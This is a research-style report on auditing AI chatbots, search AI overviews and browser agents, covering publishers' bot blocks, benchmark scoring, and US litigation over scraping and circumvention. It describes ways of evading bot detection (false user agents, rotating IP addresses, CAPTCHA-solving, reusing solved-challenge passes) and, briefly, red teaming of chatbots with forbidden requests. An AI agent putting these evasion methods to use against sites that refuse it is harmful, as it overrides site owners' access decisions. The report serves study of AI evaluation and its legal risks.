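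Auditors can work quickly by hand if they need only yes-or-no answers. For *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (2026), researchers typed the titles of 1,000 Reddit posts into Google on a single day. They recorded only whether an AI summary appeared and whether it cited ordinary or adult Reddit content. They typed the titles by hand because Google may respond differently to automated searches.

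### When publishers' blocks cause the wrong answer

Bot-blocking can affect a chatbot audit even if the auditor can easily collect answers. Most assistants look up current news on the web, and many publishers block their crawlers. If an assistant gets a story wrong, it may have misread an article or been unable to open one.

Suppose an assistant gets 10% of questions wrong when it can read a relevant article and 40% wrong when it can't. If *a* and *b* are these two error rates, and publishers refuse access for a share *r* of the questions, the auditor observes:

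error rate = (1 − *r*) × *a* + *r* × *b*

When the assistant refuses 20% of the questions, the error rate is 16%. If it refuses 50%, the error rate rises to 25%, although the assistant is no worse at reading the news. An auditor comparing the two years would probably report that the assistant had become worse.

Refusals on this scale are plausible. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues report that between 40% and 50% of reputable news sites bar OpenAI's page fetcher, ChatGPT-User, compared with fewer than 5% of misinformation sites. To the extent that an assistant obeys robots.txt, the refusals could therefore leave it with fewer and worse sources.

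Many of the broadcasters normally block AI assistants. To deal with this problem, they removed their blocks before the test and restored them afterwards, according to the appendix of the EBU and BBC study. Their blocks are therefore unlikely to explain most of the errors. They may still explain some, because an assistant using a search index built before the blocks were removed could have lacked the broadcasters' articles. Other publishers' blocks also stayed in place.

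The public normally uses these assistants with the blocks on, so the 45% doesn't describe ordinary use. The real rate could be higher, because the assistants have less to read, or lower, because the test prompts asked them to use the broadcaster's own material where possible and most users don't ask for that. The broadcasters could have measured the effect of their blocks by asking some of the same questions just before they lifted the blocks. This would have taken little work compared with the rest of the study, and few other organizations could do it.

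An outside auditor can choose publishers with different policies instead. Columbia Journalism Review's *We Compared Eight AI Search Engines. They're All Bad at Citing News* describes a test with 20 publishers, some of which allowed search crawlers in robots.txt while others disallowed them. But several chatbots seemed to ignore robots.txt, and some cited copies of articles on other sites. A publisher's robots.txt is therefore weak evidence of what a chatbot has read. Server logs would be better, but only the publisher has them, and they don't record visits to copies on other sites.

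Being blocked from a site doesn't fully excuse an assistant's wrong answer, since the assistant could say that it lacks a good source. The four assistants in the broadcasters' test declined only 17 of 3,113 questions. The cause of a wrong answer matters mostly for deciding how to fix it. If the model misreads articles, the developer needs to improve the model, but if it can't get the articles, the developer might need a licence. Even a licence may not be enough, because Columbia Journalism Review found that licensing deals didn't guarantee accurate citations.

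### How auditors collect Google's AI answers

The broadcasters left out Google's AI Overviews because these often didn't appear for news questions, but AI Overviews are common for health questions. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets*, studied 1,508 searches about pregnancy and baby care, taken or adapted from a public collection of real Bing searches. In April 2025 they ran the searches on Google with an automated browser that wasn't logged in, then rated most aspects of the results by hand.

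An AI Overview appeared for 84% of the searches. On 22% of the result pages, Google also showed a featured snippet, a passage taken from a single website. The overview and the snippet were inconsistent in a third of those cases. Only 11% of the overviews included a medical safeguard, such as advice to see a doctor. The team used a program to collect the pages, which let them cover enough searches to compare types of question, but people still had to do most of the judging.

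A program that checks Google results for AI Overviews can miss some and count others that aren't there. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) reports that Google regularly changes the code of its results page, so a program that looks for the overview in a fixed place will eventually stop finding it. For seven searches, the page contained a hidden message that no overview was available, which a careless program could have counted as an overview. Google also doesn't always produce an overview on the first attempt. An auditor who searches once and finds nothing can't tell whether Google had no overview to show, the program missed it, or a second search would have produced one.

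Auditors also have to decide which user to imitate. Hu's team searched without an account, but *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (2026) ran 500 queries from Milan while logged in to Google. Neither choice represents all users, and a difference between two such studies could come from the account, the location or the date.

### The substitutes compared

Some auditors pay a company to collect search results for them. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) used SerpApi, a service that Google has sued, to collect Google's AI overviews for 268 questions. If no overview appeared, the search was repeated up to three times. The study had to automate a browser to collect answers from OpenEvidence, a medical chatbot without a public API.

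Search-data services save auditors from maintaining a crawler, but provide only the results a standardized user would see. *LOKI* (2025), a study of scam websites, reports that DataForSEO, for instance, searches with a clean profile with no history. Such results help auditors compare countries or dates, but can't be used to study personalization. Auditors also have to trust the service's account of how it collected the data.

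Data donation is the best way to study personalization. Volunteers share their own chat histories, or install a browser extension that records what they see. Wang and colleagues cite earlier research in which the same prompts produced different answers in real users' ChatGPT and Gemini sessions than in direct calls to the model. Volunteers may differ from other users, and each asks different questions, which makes the answers in donated histories hard to compare. An auditor can make the answers comparable by asking 500 volunteers to paste the same question into their own accounts. The answers may still reveal private details from earlier conversations, so the auditor needs consent and secure storage.

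| Method | Closeness to what users see | Main cost | Legal exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying by hand | High, for the account used | Staff time, especially for repeated tests | Low |
| Automated browser | High, unless the site treats the program differently | Accounts, maintenance and slow collection | May breach the product's terms |
| Donated data | Highest, including personalization | Recruiting volunteers and protecting their data | Mostly privacy law; an extension may also breach terms |
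| Search-data service | Fair for search, with a standardized user | Fees | Mostly the service's, but a lawsuit could cut off the data |
| API | Uncertain, and different for each model and test | Fees, usually modest | Low if the terms allow the test |

These legal assessments are rough, since they depend on the country and each product's terms. In several audits, researchers accepted the risk of automation to get the version the public sees. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), for example, scraped citations from the web pages of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, even though APIs would have been simpler, because earlier work had found that API and web answers differed.

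A compromise that takes less work is to run the whole test through the API and repeat a random sample by hand on the public page. The sample has to be fairly large. Suppose that on 15% of questions either the API or the public page gives a wrong answer, but not both, and that the API is 5 points more accurate overall. Checking 200 questions by hand would measure that gap with a margin of error of 5.3 points, which is too wide to show that the gap exists. Checking 1,000 would reduce the margin to 2.4 points and take about 33 hours of copying, plus the time to rate the answers. The auditor would have to repeat the check whenever the company changed the product, and might not know when a change had happened.

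## Testing AI agents on live websites that refuse bots

An AI agent operates a browser step by step. Software gives a language model a page, usually as a screenshot or a list of its links and buttons, and the model outputs an action, such as a click or some text to type. The software performs the action and gives the model the result, repeating this cycle until the model signals that it has finished. Evaluators test agents on benchmarks, which are sets of browser tasks, and publish the share of tasks that each agent completes.

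### Why evaluators use live websites

An evaluator can run the tasks on simulated websites stored on their own server. The simulated sites stay the same for every agent, and the server's log shows whether an order went through. But they lack much of what makes real sites difficult, such as pop-ups, cookie banners and layouts that vary with the visitor's location. They also refuse visitors only if the evaluator programs them to.

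*An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) argues for testing agents in conditions as close as possible to ordinary use. Its benchmark, Online-Mind2Web, has 300 tasks on 136 live websites. The earlier Mind2Web used saved copies of pages, which restricted agents to the path a human annotator had taken. When the team checked 650 of Mind2Web's tasks, 47% no longer worked or had outdated reference solutions.

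The team also wanted harder tasks than WebVoyager's, the live benchmark that developers quoted most often. A program that ran one Google search and opened a result solved 51% of a sample of WebVoyager tasks, but only 22% of a sample from Online-Mind2Web.

### How benchmarks handle refusals

Xue's team left out websites whose bot protection stopped agents, and promised to replace any task that later became infeasible with one of similar difficulty. This keeps the benchmark usable, but the new sites will all admit bots. After enough replacements, the benchmark's sites would block agents less often than the sites people's agents visit in practice.

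Refusals by websites probably caused few agent failures when the benchmark was new. OpenAI's Operator, the best agent in the 2025 test, completed 61.3% of the tasks and failed 116. Xue and colleagues attributed 77% of its failures to wrong filters, wrong sorting or poor navigation. They had no category for refusals. If they counted refusals under "others", refusals caused at most 26 of the failures.

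In *Back to Basics*, Pham-Dinh, Ishmam and colleagues (2026) dropped 20 of the 300 tasks because nine sites blocked their laboratory's network. They left CAPTCHAs unsolved. Their best agent completed 33.9% of the remaining 280 tasks, or 31.6% of all 300 if the blocked tasks are counted as failures.

The same team cut WebVoyager from 643 tasks to 536, which raised one agent's score from 60.3% to 69.2%. Some of the dropped tasks were blocked, but others were impossible or outdated, so blocking explains only part of the rise. If the agent had failed every dropped task, its score would have risen to about 72%, so it had presumably received credit for some of them.

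Pham-Dinh's team also encountered more bot checks as it sent more requests from one IP address. An evaluator who tests ten agents in a row from the same address could therefore put the last agent at a disadvantage.

Developers handle refusals in different ways. *Emergence WebVoyager* (Akkil, Allaham et al., 2026) examined how developers had used the WebVoyager benchmark and found that some had dropped tasks or hadn't said what they did about CAPTCHAs. The original benchmark also let an agent that failed on one website look for the answer on another, so a refused agent could still pass. In the paper's revised version, each task names the site, and an agent that finishes elsewhere fails. This is a fairer test of whether an agent can use a particular site, but refusals lower the agent's score more unless the evaluator excludes refused runs.

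Operator completed 68.6% of the revised tasks, compared with the 87% that OpenAI had published for the original ones, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. Akkil and colleagues considered about 15% of the original tasks too easy. Removing those explains little of the difference, because even if Operator had passed every easy one, it would have scored about 85% on the rest. Harder new tasks and stricter rules presumably explain more. Most of Akkil's team works for Emergence AI, which makes a competing agent.

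Operator's results varied so much by site that excluding a single site would change its overall score. It completed every task on Apple's website and 35% of those on Booking.com, and each of these two sites accounts for 35 of the 535 tasks. The overall score would be about 71% without Booking.com and about 66% without Apple.

### How blocks change a score and a ranking

Suppose an agent faces 300 tasks, websites block it on 36, and it completes 198. It scores 66% if blocked tasks count as failures (198/300) and 75% if the evaluator excludes them (198/264). With access to every site, it could have scored anywhere from 66% to 78%, depending on how many of the 36 it would have completed.

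Which score is more useful depends on the question. For someone who wants an agent to buy train tickets, a blocked run is a failure. A researcher comparing how well two models navigate web pages would rather exclude blocked runs, because they show little about that ability.

When blocks count as failures, the score depends on the share of tasks blocked (*b*) and the share completed among those the agent can reach (*s*):

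score = (1 − *b*) × *s*

A developer can raise the score without improving the agent by reducing *b*. Suppose the developer of agent B has access agreements with some of the retailers in the test, and so does the developer of a weaker agent, C:

| Agent | Tasks blocked | Tasks completed | Score with blocks as failures | Score without blocked tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, no agreements | 36 | 198 | 66% | 75% |
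| B, as skilled as A, with agreements | 12 | 216 | 72% | 75% |
| C, less skilled, with agreements | 12 | 202 | 67% | 70% |

Agents A and B are equally skilled, but B scores six points higher. C also outscores A, despite being worse at the tasks it can reach. A network address outside a data center could have the same effect as the agreements, since some bot protection acts only on traffic from data centers.

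Excluding blocks puts the three agents in the right order here, but only because the example assumes that the blocked tasks are as hard as the others. If the sites that refuse bots are airlines and banks with complicated forms, an agent they block takes an easier test. An evaluator can avoid this by comparing agents only on tasks that all of them could reach, but this leaves a smaller sample. Even with 300 tasks, a score near 70% has a margin of error of about five percentage points from chance alone.

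Counting blocked tasks as failures rewards developers whose agents get past CAPTCHAs meant to keep bots out. An evaluator who doesn't want to encourage this could publish scores with and without the blocked tasks, and list those tasks.

### Websites turn away consumer agents

In autumn 2026, several large companies began refusing agents that act for consumers. Slashdot's *Websites Are Closing Their Doors to AI Agents* (2026), which quotes The Verge, describes blocks on Meta's Muse, xAI's Grok, OpenAI's Dots and an agent from Instinct. Yelp admits only agents whose operators pay for its data, and Delta Air Lines prevents agents from booking tickets. JPMorgan Chase and the broker Charles Schwab confirmed that they keep agents out of customers' accounts for security reasons. Users also reported that agents had stopped working on Cars.com and Amtrak, but neither company had confirmed a block.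 These are individual cases, and nobody seems to have measured how many sites refuse consumer agents.

*Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web* (Parvez, 2026) notes that websites can block agents deliberately or because they mistake them for scrapers. An evaluator usually can't tell which has happened. Contracts are another obstacle. According to *the coming fight to define the agentic web*, an essay from the US think tank AEI, eBay's user agreement explicitly bans "buy-for-me agents", and Amazon has repeatedly changed its robots.txt to bar AI crawlers and agents.

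Amazon blocked Meta's Muse agent in September and planned to block Google's and OpenAI's agents too, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026). Amazon is one of the 15 websites in the WebVoyager benchmark, so an agent it blocks could lose six or seven points.

Meta responded by making agreements with other retailers, including Walmart, Gap, Sephora and Best Buy, to let Muse shop on their sites. Shopify opened its network of shops to agents more generally. Evaluators who test Muse itself presumably benefit from Meta's agreements, but those who run a model in their own browser software probably don't, even if the model is just as good.

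### Amazon v. Perplexity

Amazon has also gone to court to block an agent. In November 2025 it accused Perplexity, an AI search company, of computer fraud because Perplexity's agent was shopping on Amazon for users. In March 2026 it won a preliminary injunction, which barred the agent while the case continued.

The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals, which covers the western United States, lifted the order on 4 August 2026. Law360's *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot* reports that the judges thought Amazon was unlikely to prove that the tool had "accessed" its servers in violation of hacking laws. The court wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026).

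Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the August ruling, calling Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court left the ruling in place on 10 September, MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports.

The ruling treats the user, rather than Perplexity, as the one who accesses Amazon. The court gave only a preliminary view of how hacking law applies to one tool, so Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, goes too far in concluding that no statute now lets retailers and publishers bar traffic from such tools. Websites can also block visitors by technical means without relying on a statute, as Amazon did when it blocked Muse later that month.

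The reasoning makes it harder for a website to use hacking law to force a developer to withdraw an agent that evaluators want to test. But Mike Masnick explains on Techdirt that under this reasoning a person is still accessing the site, and it is hard to decide who. In a benchmark run, that person could well be the researcher who typed the instructions. A researcher whom a site has told to stop might therefore be in a weaker position than an ordinary customer.

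### Reproducing a developer's score

An outside evaluator who repeats a developer's test will rarely get the same score, partly because websites refuse bots and partly because they change between the two tests. *CAP* (2026), a live benchmark of 420 tasks, has people prepare and evaluate each task within about a week to limit the effect of these changes. It recommends publishing the evaluation date with every score. It also keeps 228 tasks secret so that developers can't train on them, which prevents outsiders from rerunning those tasks.

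The choice of grader can affect an agent's score more than blocked websites do. Many evaluators use a language model to judge from screenshots whether an agent succeeded. Xue's team had people and models grade the same Operator runs. People judged 61.3% of the runs successful, while one model judged 71.8% successful and another 58.3%. An outside evaluator who used a different judge from the developer's could therefore get a score more than 13 points away from the developer's, even if no website had changed.

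The software that connects the model to the browser also affects the score. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports 22 runs of Online-Mind2Web by outside evaluators, using 12 language models. Claude Sonnet 4 completed 40.0% of the tasks with one such program and 36.7% with another, though a gap that small could be chance. The ten best runs cost between $171 and $1,610 each. Most university groups could pay for a few runs at those prices, so access to the websites is probably a bigger obstacle than money.

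Because so many things can change a score, an evaluator who gets 66% where a developer published 75% can't tell whether the developer exaggerated. Developers could help by naming the judge and the date, describing the network, and listing every task that they dropped or that a site blocked. They could also publish the screenshots and actions from each run, so that outsiders could grade the original runs again without access to the websites. This would catch lenient grading and hidden exclusions, but not a developer who ran the test several times and published the best result.

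### The site owner's case

When researchers test an AI agent on a live website, they are auditing the agent, not the website. A hotel site that blocks the agent obstructs an audit of a company such as OpenAI or Meta, whereas X obstructs an audit of itself when it blocks researchers. The hotel didn't make the agent and has no obvious duty to help test it, so its objection to unannounced testing is stronger than a platform's objection to research on the platform itself.

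Tests can also do harm. Akkil and colleagues point out that one WebVoyager task told the agent to book a highly rated hotel near the Louvre, when the intent was only to find one. An agent that took the instruction literally could have reserved a room that nobody would use. Banks have even more reason to refuse bots, because they can't be sure whether an unfamiliar program in a customer's account is being tested, helping the customer or stealing from them.

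According to Rijo (2026), in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*, Cloudflare lists 14 problems that agents cause and argues that websites bear the burden of nearly all of them. A site can see which company's agent is visiting but not which person sent it, so it may have to block thousands of customers to stop one. Cloudflare, which sells products to address these problems, now offers a scrambled user number that lets a site act against a single account. Signed identities for agents could eventually let evaluators identify themselves to websites.

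Server load is a weaker argument against benchmarks. The 22 leaderboard runs amounted to 6,600 attempts on 136 websites, or about 49 per site, which a large retailer would hardly notice. Tests by all developers add up to more, but nobody seems to have counted them.

Site owners also benefit if independent tests lead to agents that make fewer mistaken orders. That may justify testing without the site's permission if the tests only read public pages at low volume. Evaluators should get permission for tests that log in, reserve or buy, even though the sites that agree may be easier for agents than the ones that don't.

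Researchers can test agents on simulated websites without anyone's permission, and these sites have become much easier to build. In 2025 Xue and colleagues wrote that modern websites were hard to copy, which limited how varied a simulated collection could be. A year later, Pham-Dinh's team built MiniWeb, a fixed collection of 65 linked websites, in roughly a month. A coding agent wrote the sites, and six annotators working eight hours a week helped specify and check them. Writing the 369 tasks took three more months. The team built MiniWeb mainly to find which skills agents lack, such as dragging a slider, but it also criticizes live benchmarks for unstable tasks and hard-to-reproduce results.

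Scores on simulated sites can still mislead. When Pham-Dinh's team trained a small model on single actions, the model's score on unseen MiniWeb sites barely changed, from 38.7% to 39.2%. On Online-Mind2Web, which uses live sites, it fell from 17.9% to 8.6%. An evaluator with only MiniWeb would have missed that drop. The move to live sites doesn't fully explain it, because the score also fell on WebArena-Lite, another simulated benchmark.

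Evaluators could run most tasks on simulated sites and a smaller set on live sites that have agreed to take part. They could also have the simulated sites block some requests, to check whether the agent stops and tells the user or invents a result.

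## Lawsuits that treat bot detection as a lock

When a website refuses an auditor's browser, the auditor can often get in by changing how the browser identifies itself, as the Bamberg team did at 590 sites. Whether this is legal in the United States depends mostly on computer-crime, contract and copyright law. Between 2020 and 2022, court rulings greatly reduced the risk under computer-crime law for people who collect public web pages. Since 2025, Google and Reddit have turned to copyright law instead, with an argument that could apply to a lot of ordinary auditing.

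### Computer-crime law and public pages

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986 punishes people who access a computer "without authorization" or go beyond the access they have. Prosecutors and companies used to argue that breaking a website's terms of service violated the law. On that reading, a researcher who opened a fake account that a site's terms prohibited was committing a federal crime.

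In *Sandvig v. Barr*, academics challenged this reading before collecting any data. They wanted to test hiring websites for discrimination by posing as job seekers and employers, which the sites' terms forbade. In March 2020, a federal judge in Washington decided that breaking a public website's terms isn't a crime under the Act, and dismissed the case because the researchers no longer had reason to fear prosecution. This is the computer-crime case closest to AI auditing, but other judges don't have to follow it because a trial court decided it.

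A year later the Supreme Court narrowed the Act nationwide. In *Van Buren v. United States*, a police sergeant had searched a license-plate database in exchange for money. The Court held that this didn't violate the Act because he was entitled to use the database, whatever his motive. It compared access to a gate that is either up or down, but didn't decide whether a written policy is enough to block access or only a technical barrier can.

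*hiQ v. LinkedIn* applied this to scraping. hiQ sold analyses of workers based on public LinkedIn profiles, and LinkedIn told it to stop and tried to block it. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit found that the Act probably doesn't cover pages that anyone can open without a password. According to *The Liabilities of Robots.txt* (Chang and He, 2025), the court added that scraped websites could still sue for breach of contract, copyright infringement or trespass to chattels, which in this context means interfering with their servers. LinkedIn had a contract claim, and later that year the trial judge found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. hiQ accepted a judgment of $500,000.

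Contract law is less predictable for a visitor who never signs in. In 2024 a California judge found that Meta's terms didn't prohibit a scraping company, Bright Data, from collecting public pages while logged out. Chang and He argue for a much broader rule, under which a crawler that reads robots.txt and then takes the site's pages has accepted the file as a contract, though they concede that only litigation could settle the point. Because their rule depends on the crawler having read the file, it would make an academic crawler that checks robots.txt easier to sue than one that never looks.

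### The argument from section 1201

Congress passed the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) in 1998, partly to stop people from cracking the encryption on DVDs. Its anti-circumvention rule, section 1201, bans the act of breaking the lock, separately from any copying that follows. Applied to a website, the argument has five steps:

1. The page contains a work protected by copyright.
2. Bot detection "effectively controls access" to that work.
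3. It does so with the copyright owner's authority.
4. A program that gets past the detection circumvents it.
5. Circumvention is unlawful even if copying the page would be fair use.

The fifth step makes the argument attractive to plaintiffs and dangerous for auditors. An auditor sued for infringement would have a reasonable defense, because fair use often protects copying for research or criticism. That defense may not be available under section 1201. The plaintiff can also ask for $200 to $2,500 per act of circumvention without proving financial loss.

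Section 1201 applies only when someone circumvents an actual barrier. In December 2025 a federal judge in New York dismissed the publisher Ziff Davis's claim that OpenAI had violated the section by ignoring its robots.txt. Sookman (2025), in *Ziff Davis v OpenAI*, describes this as the first such decision in AI copyright litigation. Under this ruling, an auditor who disregards robots.txt may be behaving badly but isn't circumventing a barrier.

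### What SerpApi allegedly bypassed

SerpApi, a company of about 42 people in Texas, runs automated Google searches and sells the results to marketers, AI companies and researchers. In January 2025 Google launched a system called SearchGuard to keep such companies out. It sends unfamiliar visitors a test script that people's browsers pass in the background but most automated browsers fail.

SerpApi soon found ways around it. According to PPC Land's *Google loses DMCA bid to treat search scraping like DVD piracy* (2026), Google alleges that SerpApi made its queries look human and shared the pass issued for one solved challenge with browsers that had never solved one. Google sued in California in December 2025, complaining about the cost of answering the queries. In *Why we're taking legal action against SerpApi's unlawful scraping*, it also accused SerpApi of reselling images and data that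 Google licenses from others.

Reddit had already sued SerpApi in New York that October, along with Perplexity and two other data companies. The complaint was mainly about Google's barrier, not Reddit's own, because the defendants had allegedly taken Reddit posts from Google's search results. Reddit (2025) put the volume at almost three billion result pages in two weeks. According to Signal Census' *Reddit v. SerpApi* (2026), Reddit planted a post that only Google's crawler could see, and Perplexity repeated it within hours. This is decent evidence that Perplexity's material came through Google, but it doesn't by itself show who got past SearchGuard.

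### How the courts have treated each step

Both judges have ruled only on motions to dismiss. At that stage, a court assumes the plaintiff's factual claims are true and asks whether they would amount to a violation. Neither judge has decided whether SerpApi broke the law.

Some of Google's claims failed at the first step. On 20 July 2026 Chief Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers permanently dismissed those over search results that contain no copyrighted content. Google itself had described the results as publicly available information arranged by relevance, only sometimes accompanied by a copyrighted image. Novaknown's *Judge Throws Out Google's Scraping Suit Against SerpApi a Second Time* (2026) takes the ruling to mean that ordinary search results aren't copyrighted works. The order, as PPC Land quotes it, is narrower, covering results only "to the extent" that they contain nothing protected.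 It doesn't seem to rule out copyright protection for some text excerpts.

Eleven days later, Judge Paul Engelmayer in New York found it plausible that some excerpts are protected, although SerpApi had argued that they were too short. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026) explains that the judge limited the exception for short phrases to names, titles and slogans of a few words, while Reddit's excerpts ran to several sentences.

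The New York case also tested the second step. SerpApi and Perplexity argued that SearchGuard can't control access to a page that it shows to any human who asks. Engelmayer disagreed and compared SearchGuard to a front door that recognizes the residents' faces and stays shut for everyone else. The comparison doesn't fit very well, because a stranger can't enter that house at all, while the people running a scraper can open the same search page themselves whenever they like. SearchGuard restricts how they visit, which is an odder thing for copyright law to protect. Still, the statute doesn't say that a lock must keep out every kind of visitor, so Engelmayer's reading is at least possible.

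The two judges came closest to contradicting each other on the third step, the owner's authority. Google doesn't own the images and posts it displays, so it had to show that their owners had authorized SearchGuard. After the July dismissal, it named four sources of permission: its licence from Reddit, two agreements with unnamed partners, and its own privacy policy. Novaknown reports that Gonzalez Rogers rejected all four on 9 November. Engelmayer had accepted that Reddit plausibly authorized SearchGuard through its partnership with Google. In his view, an owner who broadly permits access controls needn't approve each technical system.

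One court found the Reddit agreement sufficient and the other didn't, perhaps because Reddit described the terms in more detail. SerpApi (2026) complained in its August motion that Google never showed the judge the contract and instead quoted Reddit's description of it.

This step will be much easier for a newspaper, which usually owns its articles or has the writers' permission to control them, and which chooses its own bot protection. The SearchGuard disputes involve a company guarding other people's work, so Google's defeats are little reassurance to an auditor who collects news articles from behind a publisher's bot check.

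Both courts accepted the fourth step as pleaded. According to Novaknown, the California orders treat disguised browsers, rotating network addresses and CAPTCHA-solving as circumvention. The New York complaint also mentions false user agents. The Bamberg team similarly relabeled its browser, though on a small scale, as a test and from Germany. An auditor who gets access without changing the browser's label has a good argument that there was nothing to bypass.

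A researcher who pays SerpApi for AI Overviews may still be liable, because the researcher chooses the queries. Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity Blasts Reddit's 'Daisy Chain' Site-Scraping Claims* (2026) reports that Perplexity said it couldn't be liable for merely purchasing scraped data. Judge Engelmayer let the claim proceed because Reddit had plausibly alleged that Perplexity set the parameters and ran the queries itself.

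Appeals courts disagree about the fifth step. In a 2004 case about garage door openers, the Federal Circuit required some connection between the circumvention and copyright infringement. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, rejected that requirement in 2010, so an auditor there can't count on fair use as a defense to circumvention. Engelmayer didn't choose between the two rulings, because he thought Reddit had alleged a connection anyway. In 2024 the US Copyright Office turned down a request to exempt AI research from the rule against circumvention.

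Reddit's main claims against SerpApi and Perplexity are going ahead, but Engelmayer dismissed its claims for unjust enrichment and unfair competition, and one under a part of section 1201 that covers locks on copying rather than access. Google had until 30 November 2026 to amend its complaint again. If it did not, the court would dismiss the case for good, according to *Google Loses Another Round in Legal Battle Against SerpApi Over Search Scraping* (Schwartz, 2026).

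### X's suit against a watchdog

SerpApi and Perplexity profit from scraped data. In July 2023 X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, the campaign group that later estimated how many sexualized images Grok had made. The center had reported that hate speech was spreading on X and that the company did little about it.

X objected that the center had scraped posts with a program, which X's terms forbade, and had used another organization's login for Brandwatch, a company that analyzes X's data under licence. X sued for breach of contract and under the CFAA, and accused the center of interfering with Brandwatch's contract and causing Brandwatch to break it. X said the reports had driven away advertisers and cost it tens of millions of dollars.

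Judge Charles Breyer of the federal court in San Francisco dismissed the whole case in March 2024. He wrote that it was "about punishing the Defendants for their speech". He used California's anti-SLAPP law, which lets courts end weak lawsuits over public speech early, to throw out the contract-related claims.

His decision depended on the damages X claimed. Advertisers had left because of what the center published, rather than because it had scraped some posts. A company that wants compensation for harmful publications normally has to show that they were false, and X hadn't sued for defamation. The CFAA claim failed because X hadn't shown the kind of loss the Act covers, such as the cost of repairing a damaged system. X appealed to the Ninth Circuit.

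The dismissal of X's lawsuit is a victory for watchdogs, but the same defenses would work less well against a section 1201 claim. X lost largely because it couldn't connect its losses to the scraping, and a plaintiff who seeks statutory damages doesn't have to prove losses. California's anti-SLAPP law also doesn't apply to federal claims in federal court. A platform that wanted to punish a critic might therefore choose section 1201, if it could overcome the issues of ownership and authority on which Google lost.

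### One auditor, 5,000 answers

Suppose a researcher in California wants to know how often Google's AI Overviews give dangerous health advice. She runs 1,000 questions a day for five days with an automated browser that isn't logged in, and saves 5,000 answers. SearchGuard blocks her browser at first, so she sets it to identify itself as ordinary Chrome and spreads the queries over several network addresses.

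The researcher's risk under computer-crime law is low. The pages are public, as in *hiQ*, and a company suing under the CFAA generally has to show at least $5,000 in losses within a year. The Ninth Circuit's August ruling for Perplexity against Amazon adds little protection, because it favored the maker of a tool and she is a user. Her risk would be higher with a chatbot that requires an account, especially if the company had closed her first account and she opened another.

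The contract risk is moderate, but the damages would normally be small. Google would have to show that she had agreed to its terms, which is harder when she never signed in. Even then, it could normally recover only what the breach had cost it. Novaknown reports that Google's own search API charges $5 per 1,000 queries, so 5,000 queries would be worth about $25. (She couldn't have paid for the API instead, because it no longer accepts new customers and closes on 1 January 2027.) A court could also order her to stop, which might hurt the study more than any payment.

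Section 1201 carries the largest possible bill, and its size depends on what counts as an act. The second and third rows use invented but plausible numbers:

| What counts as one act | Acts | At $200 each | At $2,500 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every search | 5,000 | $1,000,000 | $12,500,000 |
| Every search that shows a protected excerpt, if 5% do | 250 | $50,000 | $625,000 |
| Every solved challenge, if one covers 100 searches | 50 | $10,000 | $125,000 |

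The scenario in the first row is unlikely under the rulings so far. US copyright law requires a human author, so the AI answers are probably unprotected unless they repeat passages from someone's article. SerpApi says Google's amended complaint didn't try to revive any claim over AI-generated answers. The excerpts shown beside the answers are a bigger worry, and the plaintiff could be Reddit rather than Google. Engelmayer held that the right to sue isn't limited to copyright owners, so an auditor could in principle face more than one plaintiff.

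Nobody has settled how to count acts when software sends thousands of queries. SerpApi calculates that $200 for each query in Google's count would total $7.06 trillion, which implies about 35 billion queries, and argues that Congress can't have meant this. That seems right, but it doesn't help the researcher much, because a court that finds trillions absurd might still accept $1 million. That is 40,000 times what the same number of API queries would cost.

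Under the DMCA, a court may reduce or cancel damages if the violator had no reason to think the act was unlawful, and must cancel them if the violator is a nonprofit university that proves this. A watchdog group that isn't an educational institution has to rely on the judge's discretion. Now that the *Reddit* ruling is public, it will also be harder for anyone to claim they didn't know that disguising a browser might be illegal.

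She could avoid nearly all of this by copying the answers by hand. At two minutes each, that would take 167 hours.

### Liability and fear

In the cases described here, no court has ordered an academic or a watchdog to pay damages for an audit. hiQ was a business, the researchers in *Sandvig* got the ruling they needed, and the Center for Countering Digital Hate won in the trial court. The threat to auditors from section 1201 has so far been inferred only from two commercial lawsuits, neither of which has reached trial.

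Researchers have still given up projects without being sued. In 2021 AlgorithmWatch was studying Instagram's feed with about 1,500 volunteers, who had installed a browser extension that saved what they saw. After Facebook said the project broke its terms of service, AlgorithmWatch ended it because the group didn't think it could survive a lawsuit. Facebook said it had never intended to sue.

Most respondents to the 2023 survey that counted cancelled and stalled projects on X said they feared being sued over their findings or their use of data. X had sued the center about two months before the survey. But X had also ended free access to its API that year, so the number of cancelled projects doesn't show how many researchers stopped because of legal risk and how many because of the price.

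No similar count seems to exist for section 1201. It would be hard to produce because when such a project is stopped, it is often because a university lawyer saw a possible seven-figure claim and advised against it before any data was collected.

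## Account suspensions and the proposal for a safe harbor

An AI company can stop an audit of its own product by closing the auditor's account, without suing anybody. Safety testers are especially likely to lose their accounts because they have to make requests that the company's usage policy forbids, such as asking a chatbot how to make a weapon, to see whether it will comply.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) describes this problem and proposes a remedy. (Red teaming means trying to make a system misbehave in order to find its flaws.) A company's terms of service let it close an account or take legal action if the user breaks the usage policy. Automated systems look for violations, and OpenAI, for example, may warn, suspend or ban a flagged user. These systems presumably judge mostly by what the user types, and testers and attackers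 type much the same things. A suspension also stops the researcher's other work on that account.

Suspensions do protect the public from some attackers. Suppose a model gives in to one in 1,000 disguised requests for forbidden material. The chance that at least one of *n* requests succeeds is:

1 − (1 − 0.001)ⁿ

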